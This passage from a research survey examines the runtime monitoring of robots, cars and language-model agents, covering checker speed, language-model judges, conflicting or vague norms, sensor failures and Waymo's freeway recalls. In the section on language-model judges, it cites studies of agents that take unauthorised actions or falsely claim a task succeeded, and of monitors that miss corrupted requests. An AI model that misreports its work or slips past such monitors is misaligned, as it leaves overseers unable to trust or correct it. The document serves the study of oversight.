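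Quansah and Bonnah (2026) provide better evidence that onboard checking can run on cheap hardware. Their tool, *SENTIL*, checks formulas about how signals such as speed and distance change over time. They ran it on a $55 Raspberry Pi 4, drawing less than 4 watts, in the trunk of an autonomous car during a two-hour drive on public roads. New data arrived 85 times a second, which left 11.76 milliseconds for each round of checks. The Pi evaluated 60 formulas in 9.57 milliseconds on average and 11.09 at worst, and met the deadline in all 612,000 rounds. If every formula took the same time, four more would have made the slowest round late.

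Waiting for data can take much longer than processing them. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, built an enforcer that blocks, delays or inserts cruise-control commands to keep a car more than 10 metres from the one ahead. It needed 4.67 milliseconds per command on a laptop processor, but it took a reading only once a second. If the car ahead braked just after a reading, the enforcer would not detect this for almost a second, roughly 200 times its computing time. It can insert a command between readings, but only by projecting forward from the last reading. The worked example does not test this projection against braking, because the car ahead holds a constant 50 km/h.

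For software agents, correcting an action can take far longer than checking it. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, tested a monitor on agents that plan simulated medical evacuations. It checks where patients' data may travel, whether the agent has the necessary approvals, and the contents of documents such as cargo lists. Each check took about 5 millionths of a second, but enforcing the results added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning to each mission, because the agent had to find another way to finish. The test used a scripted planner, and an agent that plans with a language model could need several seconds for the extra round.

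Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec, a rule language for language-model agents, on a coding agent. Checking the rules' conditions took 2.83 milliseconds, while the agent's whole task took 25.4 seconds on average. When a rule's conditions are met, stopping the agent takes almost no time. Asking the user for approval takes as long as the user needs to respond, and asking the language model to reconsider adds another model call.

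Prediction is slower than rule checking. FormIDEAble, which plans how an evacuation robot should find help for an injured person, took less than 0.15 seconds with one person and less than 0.5 seconds with two. Lestingi and colleagues measured an average of about 2.25 seconds with five survivors and five victims.

| System | Work timed | Hardware | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-evacuation agent monitor | One agent event | Apple M4 Pro | 0.0052 ms |
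| SLEEC@run.time, rules only | Nine rules | Intel Xeon workstation | 1.68 ms |
| Cruise-control enforcer | One command | Intel i5-8250U | 4.67 ms |
| SENTIL | 60 formulas | Raspberry Pi 4 | 9.57 ms |
| SLEEC@run.time, complete loop | Simulated condition to instruction | Xeon workstation and TurtleBot 4, over Wi-Fi | 76.1 ms |
| FormIDEAble | A plan involving up to ten people | Apple M3 | About 2,250 ms |

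None of these robot timings includes recognising a scene from raw sensor data. The SLEEC@run.time tests supplied each condition ready-made, SENTIL received objects that the car's software had already detected, and FormIDEAble leaves perception to other components. The table therefore cannot show whether perception or rule checking would take longer on a complete robot. A rule about a "particularly distressed" patient takes almost no time to apply once the robot has marked the patient as distressed, but detecting the distress could mean analysing speech or video.

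### What a delay means for a moving car

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. It travels about 1.1 metres in 76 milliseconds and about 31 metres in 2.25 seconds. To see what this does to its stopping distance, take the maximum braking rate in Sarwar and colleagues' example, 6 metres per second squared. Once the brakes are on, the car needs

v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 16 metres

to stop. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. With a 76-millisecond delay, the car stops after about 17 metres. With a delay of 2.25 seconds, it reaches the pedestrian before it has begun to brake. Both results are optimistic, because they leave out the time needed to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes.

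A two-second delay may be acceptable for FormIDEAble's own task, which is not emergency braking. A care robot with four minutes to call for help would use less than 1% of that time on a two-second calculation. But if the same robot were about to bump into its user, it could not take two seconds to decide whether to stop. The acceptable delay depends on how soon an action becomes irreversible, so one machine may need a fast check for its movements and a slower one for its decisions about people.

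A software agent can usually wait for a check to finish. A bank transfer or a file deletion does no harm while it is on hold, so a delay of a few seconds is mostly an inconvenience. The exceptions are tasks where the situation keeps changing while the agent waits, such as responding to a cyberattack.

### How the cost grows

To test how SLEEC@run.time scales with more rules, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each default response and each exception as one clause. Rule-evaluation time grew roughly as the number of clauses to the power of 2.07, so doubling the clauses multiplied the time by about 4.2.

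This growth is harmless at the size of existing rule sets. Artificial sets about as large as the rehabilitation robot's took 3 milliseconds to check, and those matching a published set of 39 rules for a car took 15 milliseconds. Sets with around 300 clauses took less than 300 milliseconds, but doubling the number of clauses again would bring the time to around a second. If a hospital kept adding exceptions for individual patients, checking could eventually become too slow, but its engineers could then load only the rules for the robot's current activity.

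SENTIL scales better with longer time windows. It keeps only the past values that could still affect a result, so the average work per reading stays about the same whether a formula looks back over ten seconds or a hundred. Checking more formulas still takes longer, because the tool evaluates them one after another.

Simulation costs multiply. If a robot compares single actions and simulates each person separately, the number of calculations is roughly

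actions × people × time steps.

With 30 actions, five people and 100 time steps, each decision takes 15,000 updates. The e-puck rescuer simulated about 30 moves of 10 seconds each in every half-second cycle, so its laptop had to run the simulation about 600 times faster than real time, even in an almost empty arena.

Planning several moves ahead takes much more time and computing. A robot with 30 options at each of three decision points has 27,000 possible sequences. With the Nao robots' limit of five options at each point, the total would be 125.

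Uncertainty adds another multiplier, because the robot has to simulate the same action many times to estimate how often it ends badly. Quansah and Bonnah give the number of samples that is enough as

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimated probability and δ is the chance of exceeding it. To be within one percentage point with 95% confidence, a monitor needs about 18,400 samples. Halving the permitted error quadruples that number.

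Very rare events are even harder to assess. For a collision with a probability of one in ten million, ordinary sampling took 4,200 seconds on conventional processors. A specialised method on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, cut this to 8.3 seconds. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 115 metres. Engineers could use such a calculation to test a design before deployment, but it is too slow for braking decisions.

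### Language models as live judges

Language models can judge conduct against loosely worded norms, but they are slow. Five papers from 2026 compared their delay with that of faster checks. *The Agent Knew* looked for unauthorised actions, *MCAIR* for unfaithful behaviour, *NEXUS* for unsafe use of tools, *Agent-Sentry* for actions outside an agent's proper bounds, and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* for false claims that a task had succeeded.

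| Target | Language-model judge | Faster check |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 33 s on an Nvidia H100 | 32–97 ms, using the agent's internal states |
| Unfaithful behaviour | 1–3 s | 0.12–0.18 ms, once the software has captured the agent's internal states |
| Unsafe use of tools | About 1.2 s, using GPT-4o | 0.205 ms on one processor core |
| Out-of-bounds actions | 1.2 s on two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 chips | Under 10 ms for a whole run |
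| False claims of success | About 4 s | 1.19 ms on an ordinary processor |

The 33-second judge reasons at length before answering. The agents it checked took between 5.8 and 30 seconds per turn, so waiting for a verdict each time would make them roughly two to seven times slower. Processing 24 requests together saves money by reducing the computing time per request to 3.2 seconds, but it doesn't shorten the wait, because the whole batch would occupy the chip for over a minute. The fast alternative reads numbers inside the agent's own model, which customers normally cannot see if they use the model only through a company's online service.

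Faster monitors are sometimes less accurate. In the *NEXUS* test, GPT-4o scored 0.956 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, and the small monitor scored 0.881. Both were much worse at choosing the right response. GPT-4o chose correctly 55.5% of the time and the small monitor 43.5%.

The slower check is not always better. In the test on false claims of success, the small classifier found 72% of them when it flagged a tenth of all runs, while the best language-model judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, which would be tolerable if a reviewer checked the flagged runs, but not if the system blocked actions automatically.

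The price of runtime checking depends on how much the judge model reads. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) reports the cost of judging every action in a 56-action run twice, once with a short extract of the agent's recent reasoning and once with everything so far. The two passes together cost about $1.19 with a small OpenAI model and $13.87 with a larger one, or roughly 1 and 12 cents per judgment. Rereading the full history before every action means reading 1,596 action records, compared with 218 if the judge sees only the current action and the three before it. But the larger models had modest success at identifying the right moments to intervene, and only when they had the full history. One person labeled those moments, so the accuracy result is weaker evidence than the price.

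### Using the expensive judge less often

Developers can avoid much of the added time and computing by sending only doubtful cases to a language model. *Agent-Sentry* runs fast checks first and calls the model for 3.1% of decisions. This cut the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.073 seconds, although any action sent to the model still has to wait for its judgment.

Anthropic uses a similar method in Claude Code, its programming agent. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, harmless operations, such as reading files, skip the judge. For riskier operations, the judge, a language model, first gives a quick yes or no and reasons in full only if that answer is to block the action.

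| Anthropic's test | Quick answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |

The extra reasoning removed most false alarms but increased the number of dangerous actions that got through. A false alarm in this system usually leads to one retry. The system hands control to a person after it blocks the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session.

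People who approve commands manually can miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their routine requests. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and their performance fell as the session went on. The automated judge blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People might be more careful with code they care about. Anthropic calls the judge's extra token use small and has stopped charging for it on most of its plans.

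Splitting a rule into parts can save more. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a duty to disclose material conflicts of interest within three days. Ordinary code can compare two dates in microseconds, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" needs a judge. For the fall rule, a timer can likewise handle the four-minute limit, and a language model could consider whether "I'm fine, leave me" counts as a refusal. Even a judge that took 33 seconds would finish in time, though a robot that relied on a data-centre chip would need a working connection.

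### When cost is a real obstacle

Checking written rules against facts the system already has takes so little computing that speed is a poor reason to check only afterwards. A $55 computer can do the work in a moving car, and the delay would be negligible for a software agent. But a fast check can still miss problems. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that needs 7 millionths of a second per run. When the researchers corrupted the agent's requests in ways that still looked valid, the monitor's main check raised no more alarms than before.

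Computing time is a serious obstacle when a robot has only a second or two before a collision to predict how several people will behave. Money can also be an obstacle when a company wants a language model to judge every action in a large fleet. The example fleet of 1,000 care robots makes 50,000 norm-related decisions a day. At the average prices in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, judging them all would cost about $530 a day with the small model and $6,200 with the larger one. An auditor who sampled 500 of them would pay about $5 or $62. A company could narrow that gap by using the language model only for decisions that simpler checks cannot settle.

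## Norms that are vague, conflicting or local

A $55 computer can check a written rule in milliseconds, but only after someone has settled what the rule means and when it applies. That means setting a threshold for a vague term such as "safe gap", deciding which norm takes priority when two conflict, and writing down any missing exceptions. Some norms hold only in certain places or for certain people, so the system also has to know where it is and whom it serves.

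### Vague terms

Rule 171 of the UK's Highway Code tells drivers to stop at a junction with a stop sign and a solid white line, and then wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". A camera can show whether a car stopped, but whether the gap was safe depends on the speed of the traffic, the state of the road and how quickly the car can pull away.

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) translated some of the UK Highway Code's junction rules into logic that a program can run. They point out that the Code uses "MUST" for instructions backed by law and softer phrases, such as "take extra care", elsewhere. Human drivers know how to follow the softer phrases, but a program may need additional rules to stand in for common sense.

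Engineers usually replace a vague term with a number. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes several ways to choose it. German law requires a "sufficient" distance from the car ahead, so one research team consulted legal experts and used court rulings and the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h that is 50 metres, or 1.8 seconds of travel. Another team studied hundreds of lane changes by human drivers to find how much sideways movement normally counts as interfering with other cars. A third team allowed cars to exceed the speed limit by 5%, to match how authorities enforce it.

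Court rulings are the most defensible source for thresholds, since a court may eventually judge the car's behavior by them. If thresholds are instead drawn from ordinary driving, and most people follow too closely, the monitor will treat tailgating as normal.

Some monitors also report how far a car is from the threshold, although someone still has to choose that threshold. This helps a reviewer separate trivial breaches from serious ones. With a minimum gap of 50 metres, for example, a gap of 49 metres falls short by 1 metre and a gap of 20 metres by 30.

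### A fall and a fire

Two precise rules can be impossible to obey together. Under the original rules for the home-care robot, it must not call emergency support for four minutes after a user falls and refuses help, but it must call within two minutes if a smoke alarm sounds. The table assumes that the user falls and refuses help at 0:00.

| Alarm sounds | Robot must call by | Time left to call under a four-minute ban | Time left to call under a one-minute ban |
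|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 2:00 | None | 1:00 to 2:00 |
| 1:00 | 3:00 | None | 1:00 to 3:00 |
| 1:50 | 3:50 | None | 1:50 to 3:50 |
| 3:00 | 5:00 | 4:00 to 5:00 | 3:00 to 5:00 |

Let B be the length of the ban, D the time allowed for the fire call, and a the time of the alarm, all in minutes. The robot cannot obey both rules if the deadline for the fire call arrives before the ban ends:

a + D ≤ B, or a ≤ B − D

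With B = 4 and D = 2, any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall makes a breach unavoidable. If the ban lasts less than two minutes, B − D is negative, so no alarm after the fall can cause the clash.

Calinescu and colleagues put the danger period at three minutes, which is too long for the rule as they wrote it, because an alarm at 2:30 still leaves the robot half a minute to call, from 4:00 to 4:30. They also describe the ban in prose as lasting three minutes, but the rule sets it at four.

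Their repair, a one-minute ban, still fails if the alarm comes before the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds, the robot waits 90 seconds, and the user then trips on her way out and refuses help. The robot has 30 seconds left to make the fire call, but the ban lasts 60. A robot that calls as soon as it detects the alarm avoids this problem, but the rules allow it to wait.

The shorter ban also cuts protection from four minutes to one for everyone who refuses help after an ordinary fall, to solve a problem that arises only in a fire. Ranking the rules would avoid this, because the four-minute ban could apply unless a smoke alarm had sounded. Calinescu and colleagues describe such a priority for the alarm when they explain the robot's runtime safeguards.

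Part of the problem is that the robot has only one action, "call emergency support", for summoning either a paramedic or the fire brigade. A woman who refuses a paramedic hasn't said whether she wants the fire brigade. If the robot could call each service separately, it could respect her refusal and still report the fire.

### Finding clashes before deployment

A toolkit called SLEEC-TK can find clashes between rules automatically. It turns each rule into a mathematical description of the sequences of events the rule allows, with a "tock" marking each unit of time. A model checker then compares the rules two at a time. It reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other.

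The checker presents a conflict as a sequence of events and tocks, which non-technical readers find hard to interpret, according to *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025). As its title suggests, the paper uses a language model to help explain the results.

Comparing rules in pairs can miss a conflict that involves three. Suppose a robot must fetch a nurse or else phone one, must not use the phone at night, and must not leave an injured person alone. At night, it can obey any two of these rules but not all three. LEGOS-SLEEC, a second tool, translates the whole rule set into logic and searches for situations in which the rules cannot all hold. It also checks for gaps and excessive restriction.

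| Problem | What the tool looks for | Example | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A situation in which some breach is unavoidable | The smoke alarm sounds just after a refusal | Both |
| Redundancy | A rule that adds nothing to the others | A privacy rule repeats a data-protection rule | Both |
| Gap | Harmful conduct that the rules still allow | The user refuses help, then passes out, and no rule requires a call | LEGOS-SLEEC |
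| Excessive restriction | Necessary conduct that the rules rule out | The robot can never call for an unconscious user | LEGOS-SLEEC |

The last example is the flaw in the first fall rule, which Calinescu and colleagues use to illustrate the method. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that engineers should resolve conflicts before looking for gaps or overly restrictive rules, because contradictory rules can distort the results of those checks.

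These problems are common even in rules that specialists write. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, report nine case studies in which eight people, including ethicists, lawyers and engineers, wrote 233 rules. Their tool found 62 problems, about one for every four rules. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe what appears to be the same exercise but report 40 problems, without explaining the difference.

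Kolyakov and colleagues then simplified the tool's reports, removing more than 80% of the values that earlier versions displayed for each conflict. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved problems faster with the new version. This result is encouraging, but the test was very small, and each participant used the old and new versions on different rule sets.

Neither tool can establish whether a rule set is complete. LEGOS-SLEEC searches for gaps by testing the rules against a list of harmful behaviours, so it will miss any harm missing from the list. It also cannot determine which rule should take priority in a conflict. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), the tool found a conflict in a system that monitors patients' vital signs. If a patient withdraws consent to full tracking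 while the system is monitoring her outdoors, respecting her new choice requires the system to stop, but meeting its medical goal requires it to continue. The tool identified the rules responsible, but people must decide whether her wishes outweigh the medical benefit.

People may also disagree about why a rule exists. The experts disagreed over whether the consent rule for De Sanctis and colleagues' rehabilitation robot protects a patient's autonomy or merely states the law. The reason matters when someone wants to change the rule. For example, the rule also bars sharing data with unauthorised people even if the patient consents, so a patient could not let her unauthorised daughter see her results. The engineers should probably add an exception if the rule exists to protect the patient's autonomy, but they may not be free to if it states the law. A consistency check cannot show which reading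 is right, because the text of the rule is the same in both.

### Exceptions nobody wrote down

Drivers sometimes cross a solid line to get past a broken-down car, and few people would consider that wrong. Manas and colleagues describe a system that adds layers of exceptions to a basic rule. The basic rule forbids crossing the line, but an exception allows drivers to cross it to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". The exception prevents a false alarm but adds another vague term, "caution".

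Another approach, called a rulebook, ranks norms so that a car can break a less important one to obey a more important one. In one version, avoiding harm to pedestrians comes above traffic law, and traffic law comes above courtesies such as taking turns when lanes merge. A rulebook's main advantage over a list of exceptions is that it can handle situations nobody listed. But if engineers apply a strict ranking literally, the slightest gain in safety would justify breaking any traffic law.

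In a simulation by Sartor and colleagues, a roadside monitor detects a moving vehicle and a red light, and records only a "potential violation". A separate validator with more information about the vehicle then determines whether the violation is punishable, so an ordinary car gets a penalty but an ambulance does not.

This division suits a passive monitor, because a later check can correct a hasty report. It would not help an enforcer, which must either stop the ambulance or let it through before anyone reviews the case. The validator allows only the exceptions written into its rules, so it would penalise a father driving an injured child to hospital unless someone had added that case.

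### Which laws apply here

Turning right on a red light is legal in most US states but illegal in some countries, so a monitor needs to identify the laws that apply to the road it is on. Jian and colleagues, who tested 20 driving systems on Chinese roads, also measured how well a language model could do the preparatory work of tagging laws by traffic scene. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and drew up 227 tags for features of a scene, such as a T-intersection or a type of weather. They tagged every provision themselves, then tested whether the model, Qwen3-8B, assigned the same tags.

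In the table, precision is the share of the model's tags that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct tags that it found.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.193 | 0.956 |
| Looking up an official guide to traffic scenarios | 0.397 | 0.925 |
| Fine-tuning on tagged provisions | 0.873 | 0.390 |
| Learning a short prompt for each tag | 0.763 | 0.953 |

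Without training, the model found nearly all the correct tags but added about four wrong ones for each correct one. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, for example, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk" because these usually occur together. Fine-tuning made it assign too few tags, so it missed most of the correct ones. Jian and colleagues' method scored highest on a measure that combines precision and recall.

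In a live monitor, low precision in tagging would cause missed violations, because the system applies a provision only if the current scene has every one of its tags. A wrong extra tag therefore makes the provision apply less often. If a provision about obeying traffic lights wrongly carried the tag "crosswalk", the monitor would ignore it at lights with no crosswalk, and a car could run a red light there without triggering an alert. A provision wrongly tagged as both single-lane and two-lane would never apply, because no road is both.

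A missing tag makes a provision apply too widely. If a speed limit for fog lost its "fog" tag, a passive monitor would report cars for breaking it on clear days, and an enforcer would slow them down for no reason.

Even the best method got about one tag in four wrong. If errors were independent, a provision with four tags would have roughly a two-in-three chance of having at least one wrong. That is too unreliable to use unchecked, but the model tags the provisions before the car drives, so people have time to correct its mistakes. They could also tag all 310 provisions by hand, as the researchers did to create the test. Automation is more useful to a company that operates under many sets of laws or under laws that change often.

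The next step turns the relevant provisions into instructions for the car. The researchers' method scored 0.733 for things the car must do and 0.772 for things it must not do, about twice as high as the best alternatives. These scores measure how many words the output shares with instructions the researchers wrote. Replacing "left" with "right" would barely lower the score, but it could make the car break the law.

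A language model could also read local laws while the car is driving. Manas and colleagues warn that the model might invent rules or misread exceptions. They consider it safer for legal experts to write the rules in restricted English, which ordinary software can translate into logic the same way every time.

### Negotiating values during operation

Personal preferences are harder to look up than local laws. Calinescu and colleagues note that a person's consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, while a robot senses and makes decisions in cycles lasting a fraction of a second. Engineers have to decide how often the robot should check whether someone has changed their mind, so that it doesn't annoy the person or act on an outdated answer.

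Autili and colleagues propose that systems should learn people's ethical preferences during operation and negotiate between them. Within fixed limits set by law and safety rules, designers would specify how the system gathers preferences, detects conflicts and updates its decisions, but would not settle every trade-off in advance.

Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation and airspace rules are fixed, but the drone can vary its route, its sensors and how often it flies. A conservation agency may want frequent, detailed images. Nearby residents may object to cameras above their gardens, and more flights may disturb wildlife. The acceptable balance could change with the season or a village event. Under an agreement, the drone might take less detailed images near houses and avoid a nesting area in spring, and it would record the preferences and limits behind each change.

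The argument for this is that designers cannot foresee every such change, and a fixed compromise may suit nobody a year later. But Autili and colleagues list serious obstacles themselves:

- Privacy and conservation have no common unit, and most existing software for automated negotiation deals in prices.
- Some of those affected cannot take part or choose not to, so someone has to represent them.
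- People might manipulate the system by giving misleading feedback.
- The parties may never agree, or the process may take too long.
- Auditors need to be able to trace a decision back to the preferences behind it.

They say they are proposing a research agenda, not a working solution. Their plan also depends on firm outer limits, but the law contains vague terms such as "sufficient distance". If those limits are vague, the drone could end up negotiating over what it is legally allowed to do.

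Much of the benefit may be available without negotiation in flight. The agency, the operator and the residents could meet before each nesting season and agree on rules for the drone. These rules would adapt more slowly to surprises, but the residents would know what they had agreed to, and a monitor would have a stable norm to check the drone against.

### Do auditors face the same ambiguity?

Auditors have more time and evidence than runtime enforcers, which helps most with exceptions. They can find out whether a car crossed a line to avoid a child and look up which law was in force on that road that day. If two rules conflicted, they can establish that the robot had no lawful option and criticize the people who wrote the rules. They can also report that a norm is unclear, while an enforcer can't stop there because even doing nothing has consequences.

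More evidence does not always settle what a norm means, even when the norm sets numerical limits. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) examines a European Union rule that allows lorry drivers to drive for nine hours a day, or up to ten hours on no more than two days a week. A week runs from Monday to Sunday, but a "day" of driving runs from one rest period to the next, so a shift that starts on Sunday evening and ends on Monday could count towards either week.

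Suppose a driver has already driven ten hours on two days and then works a ten-hour shift overnight on Sunday. She has broken the rule if the shift belongs to the old week, but may still comply if it belongs to the new one, depending on how long she drives over the next few days. On Monday morning, a monitor that allows both readings can only return an inconclusive verdict.

An auditor looking back a week later knows what the driver did next. If she drove two more ten-hour days midweek, she broke the rule under either reading. If she drove only one, she broke it under only one reading, and more data from the lorry's recorder won't show which reading is right. The regulation has already led to court cases in Spain, France and Germany.

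Auditors therefore face less uncertainty about the facts, but often the same uncertainty about the norm. The experts disagreed about the consent rule even without time pressure. An auditor can at least explain the chosen reading and let the driver contest it. Guintchev and colleagues warn that programmers who turn such a law into software also have to choose a reading, but may never explain their choice. Two manufacturers could choose differently, so the same week of driving could count as legal in one lorry and illegal in another.

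Settling the meaning of a vague norm afterwards can also be unfair. Guintchev and colleagues stress the principle of legal certainty, under which people should be able to foresee the legal consequences of what they do. A driver who planned her week around one reasonable reading could not have known that an auditor would prefer the other. Later drivers can know about the ruling, however, and later monitors can apply it if engineers write it into their code, as the German researchers did for following distances.

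## Limits set by sensors, safe fallbacks and the domain

The rule "Do not drive in a closed lane" is clearer than most traffic rules, and a computer can check it in milliseconds. Yet in November 2026 California barred driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, from its freeways because they kept entering closed lanes. A monitor relies on sensor data, so it can apply a clear rule quickly and still get the wrong answer. When the monitor does find a problem, the system also needs a safe alternative action.

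### Correct rules, wrong facts

Arkin's ethical governor vetoes forbidden attacks by an armed robot, but it depends on other software to identify the target. Dennis and Fisher quote Arkin's team as calling it "a major assumption" that a robot could identify targets accurately "despite the fog of war".

Suppose a drone mistakes a bus full of civilians for an enemy troop carrier. The bus is on an open road, so no prohibition applies, and the mission rules require attacks on enemy vehicles. The governor would approve the strike, even though every rule was sound and it applied each one correctly.

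When real targets are rare, such mistakes can outnumber correct identifications. Suppose the drone observes 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. Its software recognises 95% of the military vehicles and misidentifies 2% of the civilian ones as military. It will flag nine or ten military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so roughly two-thirds of the flagged vehicles are civilian.

Arkin's assumption also covered measures of uncertainty, which a governor could use to block any attack when confidence in the target's identification is below, say, 99%. But the percentage has to be accurate where the drone is flying. Software trained on one country's vehicles may misidentify another's with high confidence.

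A monitor that uses the same processed picture as the system it checks will share that system's mistakes. An independent sensor with its own software could catch some of them. In the Japanese care-home study, the live camera software found 39 of 74 falls. If a pressure sensor in the floor found the same share, and its misses were unrelated to the camera's, the two together would be expected to find about 57.

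| Robot responds when | Falls found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The camera reports a fall | 53% | The camera's |
| Either sensor reports a fall | 78% | Nearly all of both sensors' |
| Both sensors report a fall | 28% | Only those that coincide |

Whether a system should respond to either sensor or require both depends on what it does next. Responding to either makes sense if a robot only asks "Are you okay?", but a weapon should require both.

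Sensors rarely fail independently. Disinfectant that damages one sensor on a robot may damage the one beside it, and a lost connection can cut the robot off from every other sensor in the home, as in Rose's case. Adding a second sensor also doesn't help when neither one measures the relevant fact, such as whether a woman who refuses help understands how badly she is hurt.

A working sensor can still miss something important when its view is blocked. Waymo issued one of its November recalls after a collision in which a car had followed a traffic officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A monitor that used only the current camera image would have detected no officer and therefore no directions to follow. To handle such cases, a monitor would have to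 store the directions and have a rule for how long they apply.

### When stopping is unsafe

A fallback is what a system does when a monitor blocks its planned action. For a factory robot arm, the usual fallback is to stop. Stopping can still do harm if the arm has trapped someone's hand, or if an exoskeleton freezes while its wearer is holding a heavy box.

A car that stops may block an ambulance or cause a crash behind it. Pulling over first is usually better, but the car needs somewhere to do so. Some software therefore tries to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, which creates a different risk.

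Waymo gave its cars a feature of this kind to avoid holding up vehicles such as public buses and school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes what went wrong. Some cars stopped correctly for a school bus with flashing red lights, but drove on while the lights were still flashing because their software calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo reported no collisions, but those lights protect children who may be crossing the road.

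A fallback can also be too weak. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that could detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road but might only slow down, even if the water was too deep to cross. Better sensors would not have fixed this, because the cars could already detect the hazard.

Whether a fallback is safe also depends on how many vehicles use it at once. Waymo had to take cars off the road during a blackout in San Francisco because they could not cope without working traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. A whole fleet waiting at dark junctions could block a city's streets when fire engines need them, while a single waiting car would only be a nuisance.

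An aeroplane cannot stop in flight because its wings need forward speed to keep it up. A drone with rotors can hover only until its battery runs down. An aircraft's fallback is therefore another manoeuvre, such as circling, flying home or landing early, and that manoeuvre may also break a norm.

Dennis and Fisher describe Ethan, a system for unmanned aircraft that ranks the options in an emergency. Planning software proposes several plans and labels each with any collision it might cause and any of the Rules of the Air it would break. Ethan then compares the plans using an ethical policy written for that kind of situation. For example, if an engine is failing, it might accept an unauthorised landing in a field to avoid flying over a crowd.

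Ethan's developers used model checking to prove that it chose a plan that broke a norm only if every other available plan was worse. As with the consequence engine, the proof does not cover the inputs, so if the planner does not account for people walking in the field, Ethan may send the aircraft towards them.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

A lane closure is difficult for a driverless car because it is temporary. The car's map may show an open lane where a crew started work an hour ago, so the car has to rely on cones, signs and any notice of the closure it has received.

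Waymo's cars had this problem repeatedly in 2026. The company reported the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cover the autumn incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
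| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated its software in June |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame | California cited this incident in its ban |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | California cited this incident too |
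| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | Waymo later recalled 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo said that in the May incidents the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A source of information that does not depend on the car's cameras, such as the road authority's schedule of planned roadworks, would help with the recognition failure. The schedule would not help with an unplanned police roadblock like the one on 6 November.

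The second cause is easier for a monitor to catch, because the car may have detected the cones and still driven between them. A separate rule against entering a closed lane could block that choice. But the car would need a fallback at freeway speed, when braking hard or staying in its lane might cause the collision it was trying to avoid.

Waymo's June update addressed both causes by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them a higher priority. It also made the cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in one. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, since slowing down does little harm if the car is wrong and gives it more time if it is right. Waymo also expanded remote assistance, in which a person at another location helps the car. That person might need ten seconds to understand the scene, and a car at 100 km/h travels almost 280 metres in that time,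 so slowing down first is important here too.

The company began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that freeway service in the Bay Area was still days away on 30 July. The update did not solve the problem. Rivers reports that Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, before the three on 9 November.

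On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV called the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures. The DMV has set no timetable for lifting the ban, and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

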